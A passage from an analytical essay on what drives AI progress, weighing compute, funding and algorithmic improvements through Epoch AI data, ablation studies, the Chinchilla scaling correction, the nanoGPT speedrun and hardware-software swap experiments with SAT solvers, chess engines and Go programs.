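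More compute has not guaranteed a better model. At the end of 2025, Meta owned more chips than OpenAI rented, although it used many of them for advertising and social media. xAI later agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic. Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in both 2024 and 2025. Yet in September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* scored Anthropic's best model at 164 on its index of capabilities and OpenAI's at 166. The best score rises by about 14 points a year, so the gap was equivalent to less than two months of progress. Anthropic's spending had caught up a good deal by then, which weakens the comparison, but differences in efficiency between developers clearly matter as well.

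### Ideas from universities

A stronger objection to the funding view is that many of the methods cost little to develop. In 2014, researchers at Jacobs University Bremen and the University of Montreal built a translation system that used attention, the transformer's central mechanism. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a thirteen-millionth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a diffusion model, the type of model many image generators use, with less than 10²⁰ FLOP. Academics also built ImageNet and the Penn Treebank, two of the datasets on which other researchers measured progress.

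The transformer came from Google, but the training run was cheap enough that the company's wealth can't have been essential to it. Google's money mattered more for employing the researchers and giving them time and equipment to try things.

These cases show that important ideas don't require frontier budgets. But the ideas might not have produced today's systems without such budgets, because attention and diffusion became far more useful when companies trained much larger models with them. As with compute and the algorithm in the earlier Shapley example, part of the gain from funding and research appears only when both are present. Crediting all the joint gain to the companies because their money came last would be as arbitrary as crediting it all to the universities.

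### Catching up with less money

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and said it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI has not published a figure for o1, but Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o, which took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and that the reasoning training added between 1% and 30% to that. On those assumptions, o1 took between 2.5 and 16 times as much training compute as R1.

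This is good evidence that a follower can get close to the frontier with a smaller training run. It is weaker evidence of how much funding the follower needs. At typical rental prices and chip utilisation, R1's training compute would cost roughly $10 million, and even the highest estimate of o1's would cost less than $200 million. OpenAI's research compute budget for 2024 was $5 billion, so final runs were a minor cost for OpenAI and may have been for DeepSeek too. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that training a model to reason at length would work, an advantage OpenAI had lacked.

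Spending by MiniMax and Z.ai gives a better idea of a follower's whole budget. In the twelve-month periods that Denain and Wu examined, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. OpenAI's $5 billion was 35 times MiniMax's spending and 23 times Z.ai's. Followers can skip experiments that others have already done, and they can train on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for this purpose.

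If followers save mainly on experiments, final runs should take up a larger share of their research budgets than of OpenAI's. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

Open models also follow the leaders closely. They generally trail by four months, as mentioned earlier, but in October 2026 Epoch AI estimated a delay of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15× a year, a developer four months behind needs about 40% as much as the leader. That gap is much smaller than the one between the companies' budgets.

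But most of the leading open models also come from companies, including Alibaba, one of China's largest. The short delay is therefore evidence that no single company's spending is essential, but much weaker evidence that progress would have continued without corporate money. Followers save on experiments partly because the leaders have already paid for them, so if the leaders had spent less, the followers would have had less to copy.

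### Whether funding causes progress or follows it

In the short run, investment has come before revenue. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent nearly twice that on compute. Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $9.7 billion. Investors covered the difference because they expected better models to earn more later.

However, those expectations depended on earlier progress. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, and the computing power that buyers added each quarter grew about 6× a year. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5× a year. The largest increase in funding therefore came after the successful product that prompted it, and cannot have caused that product.

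Anthropic's recent history shows both directions. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was below $9 billion, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan and says that lenders arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged. Annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. The new equipment can't explain that surge, because suppliers were only beginning to install it by August, and customers were paying for models that Anthropic had trained on older computers.

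Lenders were willing to risk money on Anthropic's future without a guarantee, but only for a small part of the $34.5 billion they lent for chips, and at a higher interest rate. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of that protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Broadcom profits from selling the chips, so its guarantee is not an independent judgement that Anthropic's models will keep improving.

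*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models this relationship as a loop, in which more capable AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more compute and data. The history fits a loop better than a one-way cause. But capabilities, revenue and investment all rose together, so the history cannot show how strong each part of the loop is. One of the biggest unknowns the paper lists is how companies divide their research budgets.

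By a rough calculation, if spending on training runs had stayed flat while hardware still improved 1.43× a year and algorithms 3×, effective compute would have grown 4.3× a year instead of 15×. Developers would have needed almost two years to make one year's progress. The slowdown would probably have been greater, because the companies that fund training runs also pay for many of the experiments behind better algorithms, and their orders encourage chipmakers to develop better chips. But researchers with less money might have worked harder on efficiency.

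Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, increasing their compute 4× a year would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Spending could keep growing that fast for long only if economic growth accelerated dramatically.

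## Many small improvements or a few large ones

AI companies spend most of their research compute on experiments, and outsiders see few of the results. The experiments could be producing many small improvements that add up, or little until someone finds a big one. Which of these is true affects how to divide credit between algorithms and compute, because some of the biggest improvements save more compute as training runs grow.

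Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that every frontier company regularly finds improvements that he calls "compute multipliers". A 2× multiplier lets a company get for $5 million a result that used to cost $10 million. In a 2025 essay quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he says that many multipliers are about 1.2×, some are about 2×, and occasionally one is about 10×. He guesses that together they now amount to about 4× a year, compared with the 1.68× a year that his team estimated in 2020.

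If the gains multiply, a 4× improvement takes nearly eight gains of 1.2×, or two of 2×. At a rate of 4× a year, a single 10× gain equals about 20 months of progress. Amodei doesn't say how often large gains occur, so even on his account they could make up much of the total.

Gundlach and colleagues tested published methods and reached a different conclusion. Most of the changes they tried saved little compute, and two changes account for nearly all of the gain they could explain.

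### Testing one change at a time

The first experiments used a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues replaced one component at a time with an older version, a procedure called ablation, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal values before each block (pre-RMSNorm) | Rescaling them after each block | 1.87× |
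| AdamW, a method of adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler method | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | Original formula (layer normalisation) | 1.09× |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05× |

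Each of these changes saved less than half the compute, and together they saved less than the table suggests. Multiplying the separate gains from the four kinds of change made after 2017 gives 3.55×, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four at once, they measured a gain of only 1.33×. In their comparison between LSTMs and modern Transformers, the joint gain was also smaller than predicted, at 7.9× rather than 21.7×. Their explanation is that an old part may work worse in a modern system than in its original one, in which case removing parts one by one exaggerates what each contributed.

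The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33× figure comes from curves fitted to many training runs, but the individual runs give 2.7×, which is much closer to the prediction.

Amodei's multipliers may not have this problem. If a company tests each new method against its latest recipe and keeps the ones that help, successive gains at a given scale multiply by definition. The total gain falls short of the product only if separate teams test their methods against the same old recipe and the company then combines them.

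### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

Before the Transformer, leading language models were often LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A Transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens. To see whether its advantage depends on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and "Retro" Transformers, which had the four older components, in a range of sizes. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. They fitted the same kind of curve to each family:

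L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated irreducible part of the loss. The exponent α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. It was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for Retro Transformers and 0.093 for modern Transformers.

Small differences in the exponent matter a lot over a wide range of compute. When a modern Transformer's compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's must grow 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24-fold, to match the Transformer's loss. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3, which the Transformer reached with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29× at a loss of 4.4, which took about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

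Researchers call an improvement like this scale-dependent. A scale-invariant improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes made after 2017 as scale-invariant because the exponents for Retro and modern Transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, are so close. But if the difference is real, the gain from those changes would double as compute grows by a factor of ten million, so the small improvements may matter somewhat more at the frontier than Gundlach and colleagues assume.

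### The Chinchilla correction

The second large change was a new way to divide a compute budget between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model. With ten times as much compute, a developer following their rule would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and data in about equal proportion. They tested this by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as a larger model but on more text.

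Gundlach and colleagues calculated what the mistake cost by putting both rules into Hoffmann's scaling law. The results for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, are as follows:

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
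| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Kaplan's rule makes the model so large that little compute is left for training it on more text. With the Chinchilla rule, a developer could match the Kaplan model's loss using 3.7 times less compute, even though the two losses differ by only 0.1.

This gain also depends on scale. The formula gives about 1.1× at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 7× at 10²³ and 18× at 10²⁴. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted their rule to small models, where the mistake made almost no difference. Later researchers also traced the mistake to how the team counted parameters and to a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Byrnes writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that finding it took a series of very expensive training runs.

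The 3.7× figure is based on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and Hoffmann's afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models, nobody outside the company knows which rule the developers used.

### Adding up the gains

Extending the fitted curves to 2023 compute gives the following total:

| Change | Gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
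| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes, including an assumed 2× for mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed progress. Epoch AI quotes a much larger total, over 20,000×, from an earlier version of the study.

The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule would have helped far less without larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give over ten years. On a logarithmic scale, 20× is 37% of the full gain. The other 63% appeared only because developers also used more compute, so compute and algorithms share the credit for it, like the shared points in the Shapley example.

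Counting the Transformer as one improvement is also a choice, because it combined attention, which was already used for translation in 2014, with several other components. Counting the components separately would give more improvements, each smaller. The study can show that one group of changes mattered much more than the adjustments that followed, but it can't show that the group came from a single idea.

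### One series of models, two rates of progress

Scale-dependent improvements also make the rate of progress depend on which method researchers use as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same methods but more compute each time. Its algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use all their parameters on every token.

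The table shows a worked example of this, in which compute grows 4.1× a year (the trend the study uses) and the starting advantage over LSTMs is 1,000× (an arbitrary figure).

| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000× | 2× |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1,630× | 2× |
| 2 | 16.8 | 2,660× | 2× |
| 3 | 68.9 | 4,330× | 2× |

Both columns are correct. The LSTM column shows how much compute the company would need if nobody had invented the Transformer, and that amount rises every year. The dense Transformer column shows that nobody has recently found a better method.

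Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold estimate starts before the Transformer existed, so part of it may come from the Transformer's growing benefit after researchers had already introduced it. A high rate measured this way is weak evidence that researchers were still finding new methods at the same pace.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The study's main weakness is that its conclusion relies on extrapolating far beyond its experiments. The largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, roughly 100,000 times less than a typical notable model in 2023. The extrapolation for LSTMs is even longer, because an LSTM would need about 1,300 times more compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 100 million times the largest LSTM run in the study.

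These LSTMs were also unusual in that most of their parameters stored the vocabulary. The largest represents each of its 50,257 tokens with 384 numbers, which takes up 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters and leaves only about 1.2 million to process the text. It would be surprising if a trend from such models held exactly over eight orders of magnitude.

As the section on data explained, changing the gap between the exponents by 25% can put the total anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. The large revision between versions of the study shows that this sensitivity is a practical problem. The ranking is more robust than the total, because the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the log gain throughout that range.

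Some outside evidence supports the early part of the extrapolation. At 2017 levels of compute, the fitted curves give the Transformer an advantage of about 77×. Ho and colleagues attributed a 60× gain to the Transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 20× to 50× at around 10¹⁹ FLOP from *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). The gain at that scale was very probably between 10× and 100×, but there is no similar check on the figure for 2023. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also found in its own experiments that some improvements help small models while others need more compute.

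Tuning could change the result too, because researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. To give the LSTM a fair chance, Gundlach and colleagues searched for good learning rates at many sizes, removed dropout, a standard technique, because it made results worse, and found that a second layer didn't help. But they accept that better settings could narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought that stochastic gradient descent was inherently worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

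The study's treatment of mixture of experts may bias it in the other direction. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2× gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. They disagree about the size, but if the 7× estimate is right, the reconstructed total rises to nearly 12,000× and three scale-dependent changes account for 97% of it.

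The study also doesn't test post-training or datasets, and it stops at 2023. It can't measure some benefits of the methods it covers, such as keeping a large training run stable. Its evidence that progress came mainly from a few large improvements is therefore much weaker for AI as a whole than for pretraining methods.

### Byrnes's estimate and the charge of double-counting

Byrnes comes to a similar conclusion by sorting improvements into five categories:

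1. Changes to the core learning algorithm, such as the network design and the optimizer.
2. Methods that make it practical for a model to handle long texts.
3. Optimisations for particular hardware and training set-ups.
4. Better data, including distillation.
5. Changes that he doesn't think efficiency can measure, such as training on human feedback, step-by-step reasoning and the ability to handle images.

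In the first category, Byrnes thinks that the Transformer with well-chosen settings made a huge difference and that everything else since 2018 has probably added less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He allows up to 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2× for whatever they missed. Byrnes says he has no experience of training large language models, and his rough guess relies heavily on the same study, so it adds little independent evidence.

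The distinction between the first and third categories is more useful. Byrnes thinks that optimising a careless early set-up might make training 20 times cheaper, and that even after months of work another threefold gain might remain. But these gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, so they can't multiply year after year unless the hardware or the training set-up keeps changing.

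Byrnes doubts Amodei's figure of 4× a year because, over seven years, that rate would have made algorithms about 16,000 times more efficient. Even if progress was slower at first, he thinks Amodei's account implies a gain of at least 3,000×, which he finds unbelievable. He suspects that companies count some improvements twice.

Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed and then doubles the number of chips. The larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so utilization drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5× compute multiplier. But the training run's compute has only doubled, and anyone who multiplies that doubling by 1.5 will wrongly conclude that effective compute tripled.

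Amodei's description partly supports this charge. He includes ways of running a model more efficiently on the hardware, and he illustrates multipliers in dollars rather than operations. His 4× may therefore not measure the same thing as the efficiency gains that researchers estimate from training compute, and multiplying it by the growth in compute could count some gains twice. This doesn't show that Amodei double-counted. His figure may also include better data and unpublished methods, and Anthropic hasn't published the measurements needed to determine whether he did.

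*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* reports that a reader of an earlier version also objected to the fifth category. The reader pointed out that a small model with human feedback or reasoning can match a larger one without them, which is a gain in efficiency by the usual definition. This is a good objection, and including these changes would raise Byrnes's total, though several of them look more like large improvements than small ones.

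### Improvements that don't carry over

Researchers publish many small improvements, but it is often unclear whether they work outside the paper that proposed them. In 2021 Narang and colleagues tested many proposed changes to the Transformer in a shared implementation and found that most didn't improve performance. In a 2026 follow-up, Zhao and colleagues reported the same for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

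Developers often don't supply the evidence that would show which changes work. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on openly released language models. Of these, 28 contained a total of 73 claims of novelty in the model's design or training, and the other 12 contained none. Only 19 of the 73 claims had a controlled comparison, in which the developers trained models with and without the change and kept size, data and the number of tokens the same. Another 20 had a comparison in which other things changed too, and 34 had no comparison.

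Two language models did most of the classification and a third settled disagreements, so individual judgements may be wrong. The main pattern is still clear enough to show that a long list of innovations in a technical report is poor evidence that many small gains have added up. An untested change may still work, as Türkoğlu points out, and a company may have run tests it didn't publish.

Türkoğlu also compared the models' code. Of the 48 language model designs that Hugging Face added to its main software library in 2025, 39 took at least two of their three core blocks from another model, most often Llama. Some of this similarity comes from the library's practice of writing new models as edits of old ones. Qwen3's attention code, for example, differs from Llama's by only two added lines and two changed lines, apart from an optional setting. This fits the view that network design has changed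 little since the Transformer, although small changes to code can sometimes matter a great deal.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

The best public evidence of small improvements adding up comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and a fixed collection of text. Each new record builds on the last, so multiplying the individual speedups gives exactly the total speedup.

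METR (2026) classified the first 77 records with the help of an AI model. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. On average, each record was only about 4.6% faster than the one before. Even among the first ten records, as listed in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), the largest step was only about 1.5×, from 22.3 to 15.2 minutes, and it combined four changes.

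METR judged that changes requiring little or moderate insight contributed a factor of about 21 to the speedup, and deeper ideas the remaining factor of about 1.5. One of those deeper ideas was Muon, a new optimizer that reduced training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it.

Much of the 31× came from catching up with methods others had already developed. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries gave 6.7×, adaptations of existing ideas gave 3.0×, and ideas invented for the contest gave only 1.6×. The later records are a better guide to new progress. In a second analysis, METR (2026) found that the time fell by 57% between January 2025 and April 2026, with no single change contributing more than 8%. That is a 2.3× speedup in about 15 months, or roughly 2× a year.

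According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell quickly. Over longer periods, though, METR estimates that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, with no clear sign that this was rising. That estimate relies on two contributors' memories and an AI model's guesses. A post listed in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) reports a record of 77.34 seconds in June 2026, about 35 times faster than the starting point.

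The contest shows that small improvements can accumulate faster than Byrnes's 30% a year, at least for a model with 124 million parameters. Gundlach calculates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the ablation experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain between 2019 and 2023, while the contest implies a 6.77-fold gain. Gundlach thinks the experiments probably missed some innovations, but also suspects that contestants have fitted their methods too closely to this one task.

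It is unclear how much of this progress carries over to frontier models. The gains look only slightly smaller for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at larger scales. Others, such as Muon, do work at larger scales.

The rules also favour small improvements over large ones. To enter the record, a change must immediately save time on a tiny model. A method that helped only in much larger training runs would not qualify, so contestants could overlook a change as important as the Chinchilla correction.

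## Case studies that hold one input fixed

The nanoGPT speedrun keeps the chips and the text the same, so faster times have to come from better methods. Researchers can learn more by taking software and hardware from two different years and testing all four combinations. Starting from the old software on the old hardware, they can see how much results improve when only the hardware or only the software is replaced. The earlier comparisons with AlexNet and with LSTMs cover half of this design, since they tested old methods on modern computers.

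A swap tests combinations of old and new software and hardware that are missing from the historical record, so a regression can't use them. As in the Shapley example, the separate gains from software and hardware may not add up to the total improvement, because part of it may appear only when both are new.

### SAT solvers twenty years apart

The SAT solver experiment mentioned earlier shows how large this joint gain can be. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on two computers, one from 1999 with a 467 MHz Pentium III and one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows the total number of problems solved by each group of three solvers, out of a possible 600.

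| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 158 | 240 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 281 | 573 |

The new computer alone added 82 solved problems, and the new solvers alone added 123. Together they added 415, so about half of the improvement required both. The Shapley method gives software 55% of the credit and hardware 45%. If a problem instead counts as solved when any solver in the group solved it, software and hardware each add 37 problems alone, and the two together add 111, so the credit is split evenly.

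Individual solvers gained very different amounts from the new computer. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won a major contest in 2019, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, fewer than siege solved on the new one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. If so, some of the progress in software consisted of adapting to faster computers.

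The design probably understates what hardware contributed. Fichte and colleagues limited memory to 512 megabytes and left out solvers that use many processors at once, because the old computer could not have run them. But the problems come from contests in 2009 and 2012, and developers have often tuned solvers on them, which could favour the newer solvers. The result is good evidence that software and hardware mattered about equally for this set of problems, but Fichte and colleagues warn that it may not hold for other problems.

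### Chess engines on old and new computers

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed a way to measure the adaptation separately, and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who carried it out. It uses two matches between an old chess program and a new one:

1. Run the old program on the hardware of its day, and find how little compute the new program needs to beat it.
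2. Run the new program on modern hardware, and find how much compute the old program needs to beat it.

The match at the old program's level measures how much better programmers have become at what the old program's developers were trying to do. The match at the new program's level also includes the benefit of adapting to bigger computers, so it should give a larger figure. Most estimates of software progress fall between the two.

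A programmer known as Hippke simulated old hardware by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading modern chess program, could examine per move, matching each limit to the speed of an older chip. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) concluded that a home computer from 1994 could have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. That estimate relied on general speed ratings for old chips. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke used tests of Stockfish's own speed on those chips and moved the date to 1997. Home computers running the programs of their day reached that level only around 2006, so better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress.

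The experiment also shows that the benefit of extra compute depends heavily on how much a program already has. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should score about three-quarters of the points in a match. Halving Stockfish's compute lowered its rating by only 14 Elo points when it started at 17.5 million positions per move, but by 335 when it started at 8,500. These losses may be somewhat too large, because Hippke measured them in games between copies of Stockfish, and games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

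The opposite test, running an old program on new hardware, proved harder. Hippke ran Rebel 6.0, a strong program from the 1990s, against a recent Stockfish on a modern machine. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the result can't show how far behind it was. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* therefore compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Over the same years, a good desktop chip became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. The software gain is five doublings and the hardware gain is three, so software accounts for about 62% of the progress.

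Hippke's own estimate of software's share, in Elo points, is 50% to 70%. Eight times more compute made Stockfish 3 stronger by 189 points, while the gap between the versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke divided the 189 points by each gap to get hardware's share and attributed the rest to software. But both gaps seem to compare the versions on equal hardware. If so, the total gain is each gap plus the 189 points, and software's share rises to between 67% and 77%. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the split could differ at tournament speed.

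### What regressions find in the same fields

Neil Thompson, who also worked on the regression with 809 language models, reached a very different answer about chess in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). The paper collects records of performance and computing power in five fields and fits a line to each.

| Field | Growth in compute per year | Effect of ten times more compute | Variation in performance explained |
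|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38% | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 95% | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | 51% | Error falls by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 145% | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration by BP | 70% | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |

At this rate, compute growing 38% a year would add about 34 Elo points a year to chess programs. The programs improved by 37.6 points a year, so compute seems to explain 90% of the progress and software almost none. In Hippke's swap, however, software accounted for at least half of the progress.

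The regression includes only compute, so it also attributes to compute any gains from software that improved at the same time. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe their result as including the algorithm changes needed to use the extra compute. They also measured compute in chess by how many positions a program examines per second, which rises with more efficient code as well as faster chips. The fitted line predicts that a sixteenfold increase in compute adds 291 Elo points from any starting level, but Stockfish 8 gained only 97 from its last sixteenfold increase.

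Thompson and colleagues' data also start much earlier, in 1957, when computers were so slow that extra speed mattered a great deal, whereas Hippke's comparison of Stockfish versions starts in 2013. Hardware may well have dominated in the early decades and software more recently. Even so, the 88% figure is poor evidence of how much progress better hardware would have produced without better software.

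Thompson and colleagues defend their causal reading by pointing to experiments in each field. For example, the US weather agency NOAA can test whether a computer twice as fast would improve forecasts by giving a calculation two hours instead of the usual one. Such a test holds the software fixed and shows that compute helps, but it doesn't show that compute caused 94% of the improvement since the 1970s. The regression has no term for observations, although every forecast starts from data from satellites, ships and weather stations.

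The evidence on proteins and oil is more limited. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding but could work out the compute for only five systems. For oil, they dropped three of their four companies because the data were sparse or unreliable. For the fourth, BP, they first removed a downward trend that they attribute to the easiest sites running out.

An older survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), gives algorithms a larger role. It found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which would be a third to a half of the two combined. Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth. MIRI's *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released* lists the fields as SAT solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring, mixed integer programming (a type of optimisation) and some forms of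 machine learning. AI Impacts, a research group that summarises the survey, notes that gains in machine learning accuracy had been slowing, and that progress sped up after the survey appeared. The survey is therefore useful as history, but it can't show what drove progress in deep learning.

### AlphaGo and AlphaFold

Chess programs like Stockfish 8 mostly need compute while they play. Programs that use neural networks also need it for training, which makes swaps harder to interpret. A commenter on Christiano's proposal gives the example of KataGo, a Go program with a neural network. On a single processor core, with almost no searching ahead, it plays as well as a strong amateur, a level older programs can't reach even on large clusters. Nobody could have trained the network on old hardware, so much of what looks like an enormous gain from software came from the computers that trained it.

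Google DeepMind's AlphaGo raises the same problem. In October 2015 it became the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap, winning 5–0 against Fan Hui, the European champion. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* quotes the president of the British Go Association, who called the result a "large, sudden jump in strength". But according to the summary in *performance trends in ai* (2017), Brundage thought the result was less surprising given how much more hardware, data and effort had gone into AlphaGo than into earlier programs.

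There is strong evidence that hardware contributed to AlphaGo's strength. Leading earlier programs, such as Crazy Stone and Pachi, used no graphics chips, while AlphaGo used up to 280, along with up to 1,920 ordinary processors. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it had about 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. The AlphaGo team also tested the program on different amounts of hardware, and Brundage plotted how its rating rose as the hardware increased. Because these tests held the software fixed, they show directly that AlphaGo would have been weaker on a smaller machine.

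The closest test of how an older Go program would have played on AlphaGo's hardware came in 2008, when MoGo's developers ran the program on supercomputers. MoGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by sampling many possible continuations and which AlphaGo later used too. Professionals stayed ahead of Go programs for another seven years. This is only moderate evidence, because MoGo had far less computing power than AlphaGo. Together with the KataGo example, though, it suggests that more hardware would not have been enough to beat professionals without neural networks to judge positions.

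Effort is the hardest of Brundage's three factors to separate from the others. DeepMind had a large, well-paid team and Google's computers, while individuals and small groups wrote many of the earlier programs. More people working on an old approach might have improved it too.

AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself. Thompson and colleagues put its Elo rating at 5,135, compared with about 3,800 for the best human player. Playing Go at the highest level therefore didn't require human data. DeepMind replaced it with games of self-play, which took compute to generate. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts AlphaGo Zero at the end of the 300,000-fold rise in training compute mentioned earlier. DeepMind also redesigned the network, so comparing the two systems doesn't isolate the effect of removing human games.

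Self-play works in Go because the rules determine who has won, so a program can check its own results with almost no computation. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, had no such check. It learned from structures that laboratories had determined by experiment over several decades, mostly with public money, and shared in the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold 2 scored about 92 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, while the best programs a few years earlier had scored in the 60s.

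DeepMind supplied the research team and the compute for AlphaFold, but more compute could not have produced the protein structures in the public database. In the regression on protein folding, compute explains 87% of the variation across five systems, two of which are versions of AlphaFold. All five could draw on that same database, so the regression can't measure how much it contributed. AlphaFold shows that corporate funding can make a large difference quickly, and that this difference can depend heavily on earlier public funding.

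### Language models with equal compute or equal scores

A full swap is impractical for today's largest language models, but some pairs of models come close to holding one input fixed. The earlier estimate of 2× to 5× a year comes from comparing GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same training compute.

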